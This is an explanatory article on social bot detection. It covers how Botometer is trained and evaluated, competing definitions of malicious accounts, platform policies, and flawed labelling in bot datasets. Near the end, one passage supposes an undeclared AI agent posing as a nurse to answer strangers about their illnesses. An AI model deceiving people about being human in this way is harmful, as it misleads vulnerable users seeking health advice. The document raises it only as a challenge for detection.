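# How malicious social media accounts evade detection, and why bot detectors trained on hand-labelled data degrade

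## Bots, trolls and how a bot detector is trained

A social bot is a social media account run at least partly by software, which may write or copy posts, follow other accounts or share their messages. Many bots are harmless, such as the Twitter account @big_ben_clock, which tweets every hour in imitation of the London bell (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019, *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*). Malicious bots pose as people in order to mislead. A troll account is run by a person who hides who they are or whom they work for in order to deceive or provoke. A hybrid account is run by both a person and a program, and a botnet is a group of accounts that one operator creates and controls for a common goal.

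Researchers have tried to detect bots automatically since about 2010. According to Cresci's review *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020), most early detectors judged each account on its own, using a supervised classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new cases. Such detectors often score very well in their makers' tests but worse on accounts from elsewhere, largely because of how people build them.

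### A scam link and a mayoral candidate

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, collected several groups of malicious Twitter accounts. One group consisted of 100 crude bots that repeatedly mentioned other users in tweets promising a cash prize and linking to a scam. When the researchers checked later, Twitter had suspended 99 of them.

The second group consisted of almost 1,000 automated accounts that a marketing firm ran for a candidate in the 2014 mayoral election in Rome. Each had a stolen photograph, an invented biography and location, and thousands of followers and friends, most of them genuine users. The accounts tweeted a few times a day, mainly quotations, songs and YouTube videos, but whenever the candidate posted something, all of them retweeted it within minutes. Dozens of real people tried to start conversations with them, and Twitter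 had suspended fewer than 5% of the accounts.

One tweet is enough to identify a scam account, but a Rome account looks like an ordinary person who supports a politician. It looks suspicious only when compared with the other accounts that retweet the same politician within the same few minutes.

Operators want different things from such accounts. Some sell popularity in the form of fake followers. Cresci and colleagues (2017) bought 3,351 of them from three online markets, and by 2020 a thousand cost as little as $12. Others send spam, such as links to products on Amazon. Fraud can be more profitable. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, describe how bots created false excitement about a technology company, automated trading programs reacted, and the market price rose 200-fold.

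Political influence draws the most attention. In July 2024 the US Justice Department (2024) announced the search of 968 accounts in a Russian bot farm that used AI to spread disinformation. In August 2026 X, called Twitter until 2023, reported a farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. According to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026), 200 of them were posting in ways that could manipulate debate over American AI and energy policy. Some operations also still use filled-in personas. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that relied on fake journalists and a think tank.

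### From a pile of accounts to a score

Botometer, from Indiana University, is the best-known public bot detector and a convenient example of how one is built. It opened in May 2014 as BotOrNot and had its present name by May 2017, when *botometer 1.0* (2017), a software package for querying it, appeared on PyPI. A user entered a Twitter account's name and got a score.

To train a bot detector, its builders first need examples of bot and human accounts. Davis and colleagues took their bots from an earlier project that had set up honeypots, accounts that posted meaningless messages. No human would want to follow these accounts, so any account that did was presumably a bot. Adding a set of genuine users gave the team about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans. For each account, they downloaded up to 200 of its recent tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it, more than 5.6 million in all.

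Each account then needs a label, "bot" or "human". In the honeypot collection, the trap had in effect done the labelling, but people had to label newer accounts. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, sampled 3,000 active English-language accounts, 300 from each tenth of the first model's score range, and inspected the profiles with the help of four volunteers. The annotators had examples of both kinds but no precise rules, because the researchers thought no simple set of rules would work. They spent a little over half a minute on each account and could answer human, bot or undecided. The researchers discarded the undecided accounts.

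A classifier cannot read a profile as a volunteer does. It works on features, measurable properties of an account, and Botometer's early versions computed 1,150 of them:

- From the profile: the age of the account, the number of digits in its screen name, whether it still has the default picture, and how many accounts it follows.
- From its contacts: the same sort of figures for the accounts that it retweets or mentions, and for those that retweet or mention it.
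- From timing: how often it tweets and how long it waits between tweets.
- From content: the length of its tweets, the variety of their words and the mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives, with a separate group of features for emotional tone.
- From the network: the shape of the web of retweets and mentions around it.

The total is so high because many of these are distributions, and each distribution yields eight numbers. For example, the gaps between consecutive tweets yield a minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation and three other statistics.

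The program then fits the classifier, which in Botometer is a random forest, here of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts accounts through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the average gap between tweets is under a minute. During training, the program picks the question at each point in the chain that splits the accounts into the purest groups. Purity is usually measured by Gini impurity. If a share *p* of a group's accounts are bots, its impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when all the accounts are of one kind and 0.5 when the two kinds are evenly mixed. Each tree trains on a different random draw from the data, so their results differ. The raw bot score is the fraction of trees that classify the account as a bot, so if 73 of the 100 do, the score is 0.73.

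The last step is to test the detector. Davis and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the labelled accounts into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served once as the test. Each model was therefore tested only on accounts it had not been trained on, though all the accounts came from the same collection. The detector achieved an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team immediately warned that this probably overstated current performance, because the training data were old.

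### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector judges 100 accounts, of which 20 really are bots.

| | Flagged as bot | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Humans | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of humans wrongly flagged, 8 of 80, or 10%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged accounts that are human, which is 8 of 24, or 33%.

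F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one figure, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low whenever either of them is low. Here it is 0.73. Accuracy, the share of all accounts judged correctly, is 88%, but a detector that never flagged anyone would still reach 80%. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the share of bots and the share of humans judged correctly. It is 85% in the table and 50% for the detector that never flags anyone.

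All these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which an account counts as a bot. A lower threshold catches more bots but also wrongly flags more humans. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, doesn't depend on a single threshold. It equals the chance that a random bot scores higher than a random human, with ties counting half. The accounts in the table form 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and AUC is the share that the detector ranks correctly. It can't be calculated from the table, which doesn't include the scores.

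A detector with a high AUC can still have poor precision when bots are rare. At the threshold that worked best on their labelled data, Varol and colleagues' detector had a false positive rate of 0.15 and missed 11% of bots. They estimated that bots made up between 9% and 15% of active English-language accounts. If those error rates held across that population, only 37% to 51% of flagged accounts would be bots. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) reported inspecting hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots and finding no social bots.

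### Botometer's four versions

The first version was trained on the honeypot collection alone. The second, in May 2016, added the hand-labelled accounts, on which the original model's AUC had dropped to 0.85. A model that Varol and colleagues trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.94.

Version 3 followed in May 2018 with seven collections and 1,209 features. Some of the new features were meant to detect signs of organised deception, such as a profile set to US Eastern time whose followers are mostly set to Moscow time. Cross-validated AUC rose from 0.95 to 0.97.

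This version also changed the scores that users saw. Many users had read a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance that the account was a bot, but it was the fraction of trees that classified the account as one. Yang and colleagues therefore calibrated the scores by fitting a curve that converts this fraction into an estimated probability without changing the ranking of accounts. The website showed the result on a scale from 0 to 5.

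Even a calibrated score reflected training data with roughly as many bots as humans, so the team added a second figure, the Complete Automation Probability. It applies Bayes' rule to a raw score *S*:

P(bot | *S*) = P(bot) × P(*S* | bot) / P(*S*)

Here P(bot) is the prevalence, the share of bots in the whole population, which the team set at 0.15. If a score is eight times as common among bots as among humans, an account with that score has an 89% probability of being a bot when half the accounts are bots, but 59% when 15% are. The correction is only as accurate as the assumed prevalence, which came from an earlier version of the same detector.

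Indiana University announced version 4, which changed the architecture, in September 2020 (*Botometer V4*, 2020). In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) had noticed that humans look much the same from one dataset to the next, while bots do not. Frequent adjectives helped to expose older spambots, which praise products, whereas fake followers stood out because they follow far more accounts than follow them. A single random forest has to compromise between the different types of bot.

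So the team kept the general forest and added a specialised one for each type of bot: fake followers, spammers, financial bots, self-declared bots, political "astroturf" accounts that simulate grassroots support, and other bots. The account's label comes from the most confident forest. For example, if the general forest gives an account a bot score of 0.30, which counts as 0.70 in favour of "human", and the fake-follower forest gives it 0.90, the account is labelled a bot, probably a fake follower.

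In cross-validation the released model reached an AUC of 0.99. It did less well on other collections but still improved on version 3. Across six of them, average recall rose from 42% to 84%, precision from 52% to 64%, and F1 from 47% to 73%. However, two of the six shared some bots with the training data, and when the team pooled the test collections, F1 rose only from 73% to 77%. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues caution that such results depend heavily on the choice of datasets, and that anyone can pick examples that make a given method look bad.

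They also dropped the honeypot collection. The new model had scored 332 accounts labelled "human" as likely bots, and most of them came from that collection. The team checked 50 and found that most of the labels were out of date because the accounts had gone idle, turned to spam or come under the control of outside applications. By then Botometer was answering more than half a million queries a day. Researchers later lost free access to Twitter's data, and since June 2024 Botometer has relied on data from before June 2023, according to the project's software notes, OSoMe's *botometer*.

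### What the procedure takes for granted

Labelling accounts as bots or humans assumes an agreed definition of a bot, but Yang and colleagues concede in their 2019 paper that "social bot" has no objective, generally accepted definition, and hybrid accounts fit neither label. Varol's team discarded the accounts its annotators were undecided about, which kept the hardest cases out of both training and testing.

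A classifier is trained as if its labels were correct, but a label is only an estimate of the ground truth (what the account really is). The labels used to test the classifier come from the same source, so if annotators consistently make the same mistake, a classifier that copies it will have those errors scored as correct.

A detector's score on held-out accounts is a reliable guide to its performance in use only if the labelled sample is representative. If the sample consists of honeypot followers, the held-out accounts are honeypot followers too, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the detector will perform on the Rome accounts. Any such difference between the accounts a detector was trained on and those it is used on is called distribution shift.

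Finally, releasing a detector assumes that accounts will not react to it. Botometer gave its scores to anyone with a Twitter account, including the people who ran bots.

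## What counts as a malicious account

People who call a social media account a bot may mean that software runs it, that its owner is pretending to be someone else, that it works with other accounts, or that it does damage. An account can have any one of these properties without the others, so there are four criteria to keep apart:

- Automation: software carries out at least some of the account's actions, such as posting or following.
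- False identity: the account misleads people about who runs it or whom that person works for. A pseudonym alone doesn't meet this criterion.
- Coordination: several accounts act together, either because one operator controls them or because their owners have agreed to.
- Harm: the account's activity damages someone, for example through fraud or by making a politician look more popular than they are.

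| Account | Automation | False identity | Coordination | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled bot that posts one city's weather | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paid troll who argues about politics under an invented name | No | Yes | Usually | Usually intended |
| Hybrid account of a real supporter, who writes some posts and lets a campaign's app repost others | Partly | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Bought follower with an invented profile | Usually | Yes | Yes, with the seller's other accounts | Small for each account |
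| Sincere activist who posts all day | No | No | Sometimes, openly | No |
| AI agent that openly declares itself | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Depends on what it does |

Four of the six accounts use some automation and two have a false identity, but only the bought follower is in both groups. A ban on bots would remove the weather service but not the troll. The activist breaks no rule against automation or deception, but a classifier that uses posting rate as a feature may still label the account a bot.

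Harm is the hardest criterion to apply, because it depends on how other people respond. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023) notes that some studies found bots played a prominent part in spreading problematic content while others found the opposite, and that researchers have hardly measured the effects of bots.

### How researchers define a bot

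The same team defines social bots as accounts that are at least partially automated. Because this definition depends only on automation, it covers the weather bot, the supporter's account and the AI agent but excludes the troll, however deceptive. It also sets no minimum level of automation, so read literally, it includes a journalist who schedules one post each morning.

Other definitions include deception. Veit and Lones (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection*, first describe a bot as an artificial user that acts and appears as a real user would. They later cite a second definition, a computer algorithm that produces content and interacts with users, and give a helpful reminder service as an example. The labelled weather bot fits the second definition but arguably not the first.

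Definitions differ partly because several fields study these accounts. According to *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, computer scientists tend to define bots by technical features such as activity levels and degree of automation, while social scientists care more about the political or social consequences. Some researchers also divide hybrid accounts, or cyborgs, into human-assisted bots and bot-assisted humans.

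The review also describes a typology by Stieglitz and colleagues, who sorted bots by intent and by how closely they imitate humans. Most bots are either benign and open about what they are, like news bots, or malicious and built to pass as people. These benign bots are easy to identify, so most detection research has focused on the malicious ones. The typology covers only automated accounts and divides them by criteria close to false identity and harm.

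Malicious bots also differ in what they do, so version 4 of Botometer has a separate random forest for each type. Cresci and colleagues point out that a detector built to notice synchronised retweeting would probably be useless against accounts that only follow people.

Disinformation also comes from sources other than bots, including trolls who work for states, users who collude with one another, and people who unknowingly pass on false material. This last group meets none of the first three criteria, since its members are real, sincere and often acting alone.

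### What the platforms prohibit

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines inauthentic behaviour without mentioning software. Its policy *Inauthentic Behavior*, as it stood in November 2026, mainly prohibits networks of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups that the same people control in order to deceive Meta or its users, or to escape enforcement. In the more serious form, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, false identities are central to the operation and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The Rome accounts that all retweeted the same mayoral candidate would fit the general rule whether a program or people ran them.

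Meta's definition has changed, however. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) reported that Facebook had taken down more than 50 networks in a year, and the targets were campaigns that sought to manipulate public debate. Meta later made that aim a requirement of its definition, then dropped the requirement. A network of false identities that sells fake investments could now qualify, so counts of networks from 2019 and 2026 would not be comparable.

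X focuses more on automation, but objects to it only when the owner hasn't declared it or it breaks other rules. X's *About automated account labels* gives vaccine-appointment and disaster-warning bots as examples of useful automated accounts. X's *Developer Agreement* requires such accounts to carry an "Automated" label, name their operator in their profile and link to a human-managed account. X also lets one owner run separate weather-alert accounts for New York and Los Angeles, but not post identical content from several accounts.

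This approach goes back to an experiment in 2021, when ten developers volunteered to label their 532 bots. Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* explained that the labels didn't call a bot good or bad, and that the company accepted bots that kept to its rules. A labelling rule also usefully turns automation into a question of identity, because an unlabelled bot conceals what it is. The rule works less well for hybrid accounts, because X tells users that a labelled account is not run by a human.

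X's *Authenticity* (2025) covers the other criteria, prohibiting unauthorised automation, invented personas that deceive, and the use of multiple accounts to inflate a post or trend. According to its *California Terms of Service Report*, X formed this policy by merging its rules on spam, impersonation, scams and other inauthentic activity, so "inauthentic" now covers both stolen profile photographs and phishing scams.

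The policy explicitly allows people to coordinate sincerely in support of a cause, so the activist in the table is within the rules unless they send strangers bulk unsolicited replies. The supporter with the campaign app is more likely to break the policy, because X forbids using automation to drive attention to accounts or websites. The same supporter would probably not break Meta's rule on inauthentic behaviour, since the account belongs to a real person.

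X accepts declared AI agents that follow its rules, and it labels accounts created through its bot service "Automated by @owner". In July 2026 it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies and fake engagement (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). In August it gave businesses a way to run their own chatbot accounts (Hutchinson, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*, 2026), and in October it introduced a check on whether humans run suspect profiles (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026).

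TikTok's rules fall between the two. The guidelines in TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed in California in April, prohibit covert influence operations, which are networks of accounts that work together to mislead people and influence public discussion. They also prohibit misleading people with invented people or organisations, using automation to run many accounts or send repetitive content, and trading in followers. Ordinary users may have several accounts. TikTok introduced new guidelines on 24 September 2026, but the substantive changes identified by the tracking site ConductAtlas concerned regulated goods.

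TikTok also requires creators to label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and X is testing automatic labels for posts that AI may have generated, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*. These labels describe how a post was made, which doesn't settle whether a person or a program runs the account. A person can publish an AI-generated video by hand, and a program can repost a photograph that a person took. The two questions overlap in TikTok's plan to test detection of accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine, which Southern (2026) covered in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*.

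Bought followers are the only type of account that all three companies prohibit on nearly every ground. Meta bans buying, selling or exchanging likes, shares and follows, whoever supplies them, so a real person who follows an account for money also breaks the rule.

### How the definition changes the count

*TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's US business removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter and prevented the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts. Neither figure measures how common such accounts are among users, though a headline could present either as the number of bad accounts on TikTok. An operator who tries and fails to register a thousand accounts, for example, may add a thousand to the second figure without reaching a viewer.

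Academic estimates of prevalence vary just as much with the population studied. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* cites 2019 estimates of 11% for all Facebook accounts and 71% for Twitter users who mentioned trending American stocks.

The best-known dispute over the share of fake accounts on a platform began in 2022, after Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. Twitter had told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its monetisable daily active users, which are accounts that log in on a given day through a website or app able to show advertisements. In May Musk suggested that the share might be 20% or much higher. In July he tried to abandon the purchase, citing the bot figures as a main reason, and Twitter sued.

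In a countersuit, Musk's lawyers used Botometer to argue that about a third of visible accounts were false or spam. Twitter replied that Botometer had earlier rated Musk's own account as probably a bot. Musk completed the purchase in October, before the trial, so no court decided who was right.

Commentators often set Twitter's figure beside Varol and colleagues' estimate from 2017. The three numbers measured different things:

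| Estimate | Population | What counted | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: under 5% | Accounts that logged in that day where Twitter could show advertisements | False or spam accounts that Twitter had not already excluded | Staff reviewed a sample, with access to private data |
| Varol and colleagues: 9% to 15% | English-language accounts that tweeted regularly | Accounts that resembled known bots, harmless or not | A classifier scored public data |
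| Musk's countersuit: about a third | "Visible" accounts | Accounts that Botometer scored as likely bots | A classifier scored public data |

Twitter's estimate and the academic one cover very different populations. Only Twitter's population includes people who log in every day but never tweet, and only the academic one includes programs that tweet through Twitter's data interface without ever opening the app. The estimates also count different kinds of account, so a harmless weather bot raises the academic estimate, while a person who sends spam by hand raises Twitter's.

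An invented example shows how far apart two correct answers can be. Suppose that 1,000 accounts open an app on a given day and 40 of them, or 4%, are false. Only 370 of the 1,000 tweet often enough to enter a study of active accounts, and 20 of these are false accounts run by software. The study also includes 30 accounts run by software that tweet without opening the app. It would therefore find 50 bots among 400 accounts, or 12.5%, and both percentages would be correct.

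Twitter may still have been wrong. Its reviewers relied on information that outsiders could not see, such as IP addresses and phone numbers, so nobody else could repeat the review. The academic estimate was open to inspection, but it included the classifier's errors, and such estimates become less reliable as a detector ages. Cresci and colleagues cite the court dispute as a prime example of how difficult and ambiguous it is to track social bots.

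Later papers have also dropped qualifications from the 2017 estimate. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* gives it as about 15% of all active Twitter accounts, using only the top of the range and omitting the restriction to English. Veit and Lones give the full range but apply it to "users", without the restriction to active accounts. Their paper appeared in 2025, when the platform had a new name, a new owner and different rules.

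### Whether to look for automation at all

Even a perfect detector of automation would miss paid trolls, who are human, and flag harmless bots that post weather reports. Partly for this reason, some people who work on platform safety prefer to look for coordinated deception. Yoel Roth and Nick Pickles, then at Twitter, argued for this in 2020. In a review published the same year, Cresci recommended that future work measure the extent of inauthentic coordination instead of trying to classify individual accounts.

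The review's main reason was that advances in AI were making single bots indistinguishable from genuine users, whereas a botnet, like the Rome accounts, still leaves traces as a group. The methods that look for those traces need fewer hand labels, or none. A rule about conduct also lasts longer than a rule about technology, because the deception is the same if an operator replaces a program with hired staff, or hired staff with a language model.

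Cresci and colleagues replied in 2023 that bot detection has produced results. Platforms have adopted detectors that researchers built and used them to remove large numbers of malicious accounts. In other cases, platforms removed accounts after a study identified them, or independently removed much the same accounts that a study had found. They conclude that detecting some malicious bots is better than detecting none. Their examples show that a search for automation can lead to harmful campaigns, but not how many harmless accounts the same detectors flagged, or whether a search for coordination would have found the campaigns as well.

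Coordination is also hard to judge from outside. Fans who all repost a singer's announcement within minutes and protesters who have agreed on a hashtag look much like the Rome accounts. They differ from a botnet in who controls the accounts, which a platform can investigate through login records that independent researchers don't have. Cresci's review warns that "coordinated" and "not coordinated" may be as crude a pair of categories as "bot" and "human".

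Undeclared AI agents are also a problem for any definition of a malicious account that ignores automation. For example, an agent acting alone might pose as a nurse and reply to strangers about their illnesses. There is no coordination to find, and the agent is lying about its identity largely by claiming to be a person, so an investigator has to show that the account is automated to prove the deception.

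The better policy for platforms seems to be to punish deception and treat automation as evidence of it, which is roughly what X's labelling rule does. Researchers who see only public data can rarely prove who controls an account, so many of them still ask whether software runs it, and train their detectors on accounts that someone has labelled "bot" or "human".

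## Where the labels come from

Only an account's operator and, to some extent, the platform can know whether software runs the account. Operators of malicious accounts hide it. Platforms can check login records and phone numbers, but Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that platforms keep their removal systems secret and may have reason to misstate how common bots are.

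Even a public suspension shows only that the company enforced a rule, not that software ran the account. Social Media Today listed conduct for which Twitter banned bot accounts, including buying engagement, running overlapping accounts and stuffing posts with unrelated hashtags, all of which a person can do by hand.

People outside the platforms have to infer whether an account is a bot. In *Botometer 101*, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) call the lack of ground truth a critical problem and say even experienced researchers cannot easily classify accounts in the grey area between human and bot. They still use labels as a stand-in for the truth, because the datasets contain many typical bots and a detector trained on this data is useful in practice.

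Their paper lists the 14 datasets behind version 4 of Botometer and how each got its labels. Datasets labelled only by people inspecting accounts one at a time supply 2,882 of the 37,575 bots, or about 8%. Nearly half come from a single collection of spam accounts that posted links to pornographic sites. For most of the others, somebody labelled a whole group of accounts as bots because of where they came from or what they had in common, so a mistake affects the whole group.

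| Dataset | Bots | Humans | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| fake-followers-2015 | 3,351 | 0 | Researchers bought the accounts as followers |
| caverlee-2011 | 22,223 | 19,276 | The "bots" approached decoy accounts |
| yang-2013 | 1,000 | 10,000 | The "bots" posted links to blacklisted sites |
| botwiki | 698 | 0 | The owners declared the accounts to be bots |
| Genuine accounts in cresci-2017 | 0 | 3,474 | The users answered a question |
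| celebrity | 0 | 5,918 | The accounts belong to celebrities |
| TwiBot-20 | 6,589 | 5,237 | Crowdworkers and researchers judged each account |
| TwiBot-22 | 139,943 | 860,057 | Rules and classifiers, guided by 1,000 expert labels |

### Labels for whole groups

Buying followers gives a researcher good evidence that the accounts are for sale. It doesn't prove that software runs them, since a vendor can also pay real people to follow a customer. A dataset collected this way also contains only the accounts that a few vendors were selling at the time.

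Decoy accounts, or honeypots, attract whoever is looking for strangers to contact. Researchers collected caverlee-2011, which trained the first version of Botometer, by running decoys from December 2009 to August 2010. They called the accounts they caught "content polluters" and, as Gallwitz and Kreil point out, never claimed that these were automated. The word "bot" came from researchers who reused the data, including the makers of Botometer. A person paid to advertise a product could easily have approached a decoy, but the Rome accounts, which mainly served one candidate, would probably have ignored it.

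The yang-2013 dataset came from a crawl of Twitter's network. Its spammers are accounts that had linked to malicious sites on public blacklists, and its "genuine" accounts came from the rest of the crawl. The spammer label covers both people and programs that spread known scams. A bot that posted no links, or linked only to sites that nobody had blacklisted yet, could have been labelled genuine.

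Suspensions have the same weakness. A dataset that treated suspension as the mark of a bot would have labelled nearly all of the Rome bots "human". Takedown archives, which list accounts that a platform removed together as one operation, are stronger evidence because the platform has investigated who controlled them. But platforms such as Meta remove networks for deception, so the archives are better suited to training detectors of coordinated inauthentic behaviour than detectors of automation.

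Owners who declare their bots supply the most reliable labels. The accounts in Botwiki, for example, post generative art or announce world holidays, and none of them tries to pass as a person. A detector can learn little about deception from them, and one trained on deceptive bots also seems to learn little about declared bots. In May 2019, before Botometer's makers had trained it on such accounts, it misclassified 60.7% of Botwiki's bots as human, according to Gallwitz and Kreil. Researchers have also begun to collect bots that revealed themselves by accident, mostly through mistakes in generated text.

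Researchers also need evidence to label an account as human. The genuine accounts in cresci-2017 came from a project on natural disasters, in which an automated account asked people who had tweeted the word "earthquake" for more information. Those who replied counted as human. Another dataset consists of accounts that followed @TheFakeProject and passed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

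Passing either test is good evidence that a person was present at that moment, but the same person may leave a program to run the account for the rest of the day. Cresci and colleagues warn against labelling hybrid accounts "human" just because they can reply to a message. The method also selects people willing to answer a stranger, all of whom in this case had used the same word. As of 2026, a language model can also answer such a question.

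Another shortcut is to label the accounts of well-known people as human. Gallwitz and Kreil found that in April 2018 Botometer scored 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4%, and they suspect that Botometer's makers had added these accounts to the training data as humans. If so, the improvement is weak evidence that Botometer had become better at recognising ordinary people.

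Finally, users often accuse one another of being bots. In *You Are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner ask whether these accusations are a valid signal at all, and how many it would take before researchers could assume that an account was automated. One reason to doubt the accusations is that people are more likely to think an account is a bot when they disagree with its opinions.

### TwiBot-20: five judgements per account

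In *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) tried to make individual judgements more reliable. They started from 40 accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, followed links outward until they had 229,573 accounts, and labelled 11,826 of them.

Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, labelled the accounts using a guide to five signs of a bot: irrelevant or unoriginal tweets, highly automated activity, links to phishing sites or advertising, repeated identical tweets, and irrelevant links. Five workers judged each account and could answer "undecided". The workers also judged some accounts that were obviously bots or obviously human, and only answers from workers who got more than 80% of these right were kept.

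The team labelled all verified Twitter accounts as human. For the others, it accepted a label if four of the five workers agreed. If they did not, the team sent the account a direct message with simple questions and judged any reply. It then examined the remaining accounts itself and discarded those its members could not agree on.

These precautions reduce careless errors but not errors that all the workers share. Automated activity is the only one of the five signs that involves software, and a human spammer could show the other four. Because of the rule for verified accounts, Hays and colleagues could also predict most of the labels from verification alone.

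Feng and colleagues checked the labels against traits that earlier studies had attributed to bots. As expected, the accounts labelled "bot" had fewer followers relative to the number they followed, and slightly more random screen names, than those labelled "human". Unexpectedly, they had also tweeted less, and the team concluded that bots had learned to post in short bursts to escape detection. That may be right, but if unexpected results can be explained as evasion, hardly any result could have counted against the labels.

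Gallwitz and Kreil describe another error that annotators share. An annotator's verdict, like Botometer's Complete Automation Probability, depends on an assumption about how common bots are. Annotators who have read that bots are very common will therefore label too many people as bots, and a detector trained on their labels will seem to confirm what they had read.

### TwiBot-22: a million labels from a thousand

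At the pace of Varol's volunteers, five judgements on each of a million accounts would take more than 40,000 hours. Feng, Tan and colleagues, in *TwiBot-22*, instead used weak supervision, which combines many unreliable automatic labels and so needs far fewer careful ones. They worked in five steps:

1. Seventeen researchers from the team's own group, all active Twitter users who knew the research on bots, labelled 1,000 accounts chosen at random from the dataset. Five of them judged each account as human, bot or not sure, and the majority decided.
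2. The team set aside 200 of these accounts for testing and trained seven classifiers on the other 800. Three used profile features such as account age and follower count, and four were neural networks.
3. It wrote eight labelling rules by hand, based on spam keywords in tweets and profiles and on properties such as verified status.
4. It ran the classifiers on all the accounts and, for each classifier, threw out the 40% of predictions with the highest uncertainty. If a classifier gives an account a probability *p* of being a bot, the uncertainty is −(*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)), which is greatest when *p* is 0.5.
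5. A program called Snorkel combined the remaining votes into a probability for each account. The team then trained a last neural network on these probabilities, and its output became the final labels.

Snorkel estimates how reliable each source is without using the true labels, based on how often the sources agree with one another, and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. The simplest version assumes that bots and humans are equally common and that the sources make their mistakes independently. A source that is right with probability *a* then gets the weight ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). This is 2.2 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one that is right 60% of the time, so one source of the first kind outweighs five of the second.

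The method cancels out errors that differ from source to source, but it passes on errors that the sources share. For example, the owner of a small shop might write every post by hand and often use the words "free" and "discount". A keyword rule votes "bot". If the 17 researchers tended to mistake promotional accounts for bots, the seven classifiers will have learned that mistake from the same 800 examples, and they vote "bot" too. Snorkel then treats their agreement as a sign that they are all reliable. The final network learns the pattern and applies it to similar shops, including those that never triggered the keyword rule. Discarding uncertain predictions doesn't help, because the classifiers are confident about the shop.

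The final labels matched the researchers' verdicts on 90.5% of the 200 test accounts. This figure is not comparable to the 80% standard in TwiBot-20, which was the pass mark for workers on obvious cases, although Feng and colleagues present it as a considerable improvement. Only 14% of the accounts in the finished dataset are labelled "bot". If the proportion was similar among the 200, labelling every account "human" would have matched the researchers on about 86% of them.

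If the labels were 90.5% accurate across the whole dataset, about 95,000 would be wrong. If half of those were humans labelled "bot", about a third of the accounts labelled "bot" would be human.

The team also asked six researchers to judge 500 random accounts from each of its two datasets, and the researchers agreed more often with the labels in TwiBot-22. This supports the claim that TwiBot-22 has better labels, but the researchers came from the same field as the team and may have shared that field's assumptions.

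### Looking again at the "bots"

Gallwitz and Kreil instead started with accounts that a detector had already flagged and tried to find out who ran them. They first repeated a study by Keller and Klinger, who had reported that social bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9% of seven German parties' Twitter followers during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the followers of the same parties and applied the same Botometer threshold, which flagged 270,572 of 521,991 accounts, or 51.8%.

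They sorted the flagged accounts by score and examined every 2,500th, 109 in all. They checked when each account posted, which apps it used, and its conversations with other users, and concluded that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, including a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account. Many others had been idle for months or years. Six had sent at least one tweet through a game app.

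For a second test they used Dunn and colleagues' study of vaccine-critical tweets, the only peer-reviewed Botometer study for which they managed to get the list of supposed bots. The list contained 197,971 accounts, and they took every 1,500th, or 132. Eleven no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, they judged 116 to be people or organisations with no sign of automation, including paediatricians, a former director at the World Health Organization and a kidney department in Nebraska. At least two accounts were in the study because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a dog, which mentioned vaccinations. The other five of the 121 were partly automated, but none spread vaccine-critical content.

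Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer over three months on 4,134 accounts known to be bots or humans. It mistook bots for humans and humans for bots, especially in German. The researchers advised checking its results by hand, and two later teams did. One found no bots among 500 accounts, 29 of which Botometer had flagged. The other checked 68 flagged accounts and confirmed that one was a bot.

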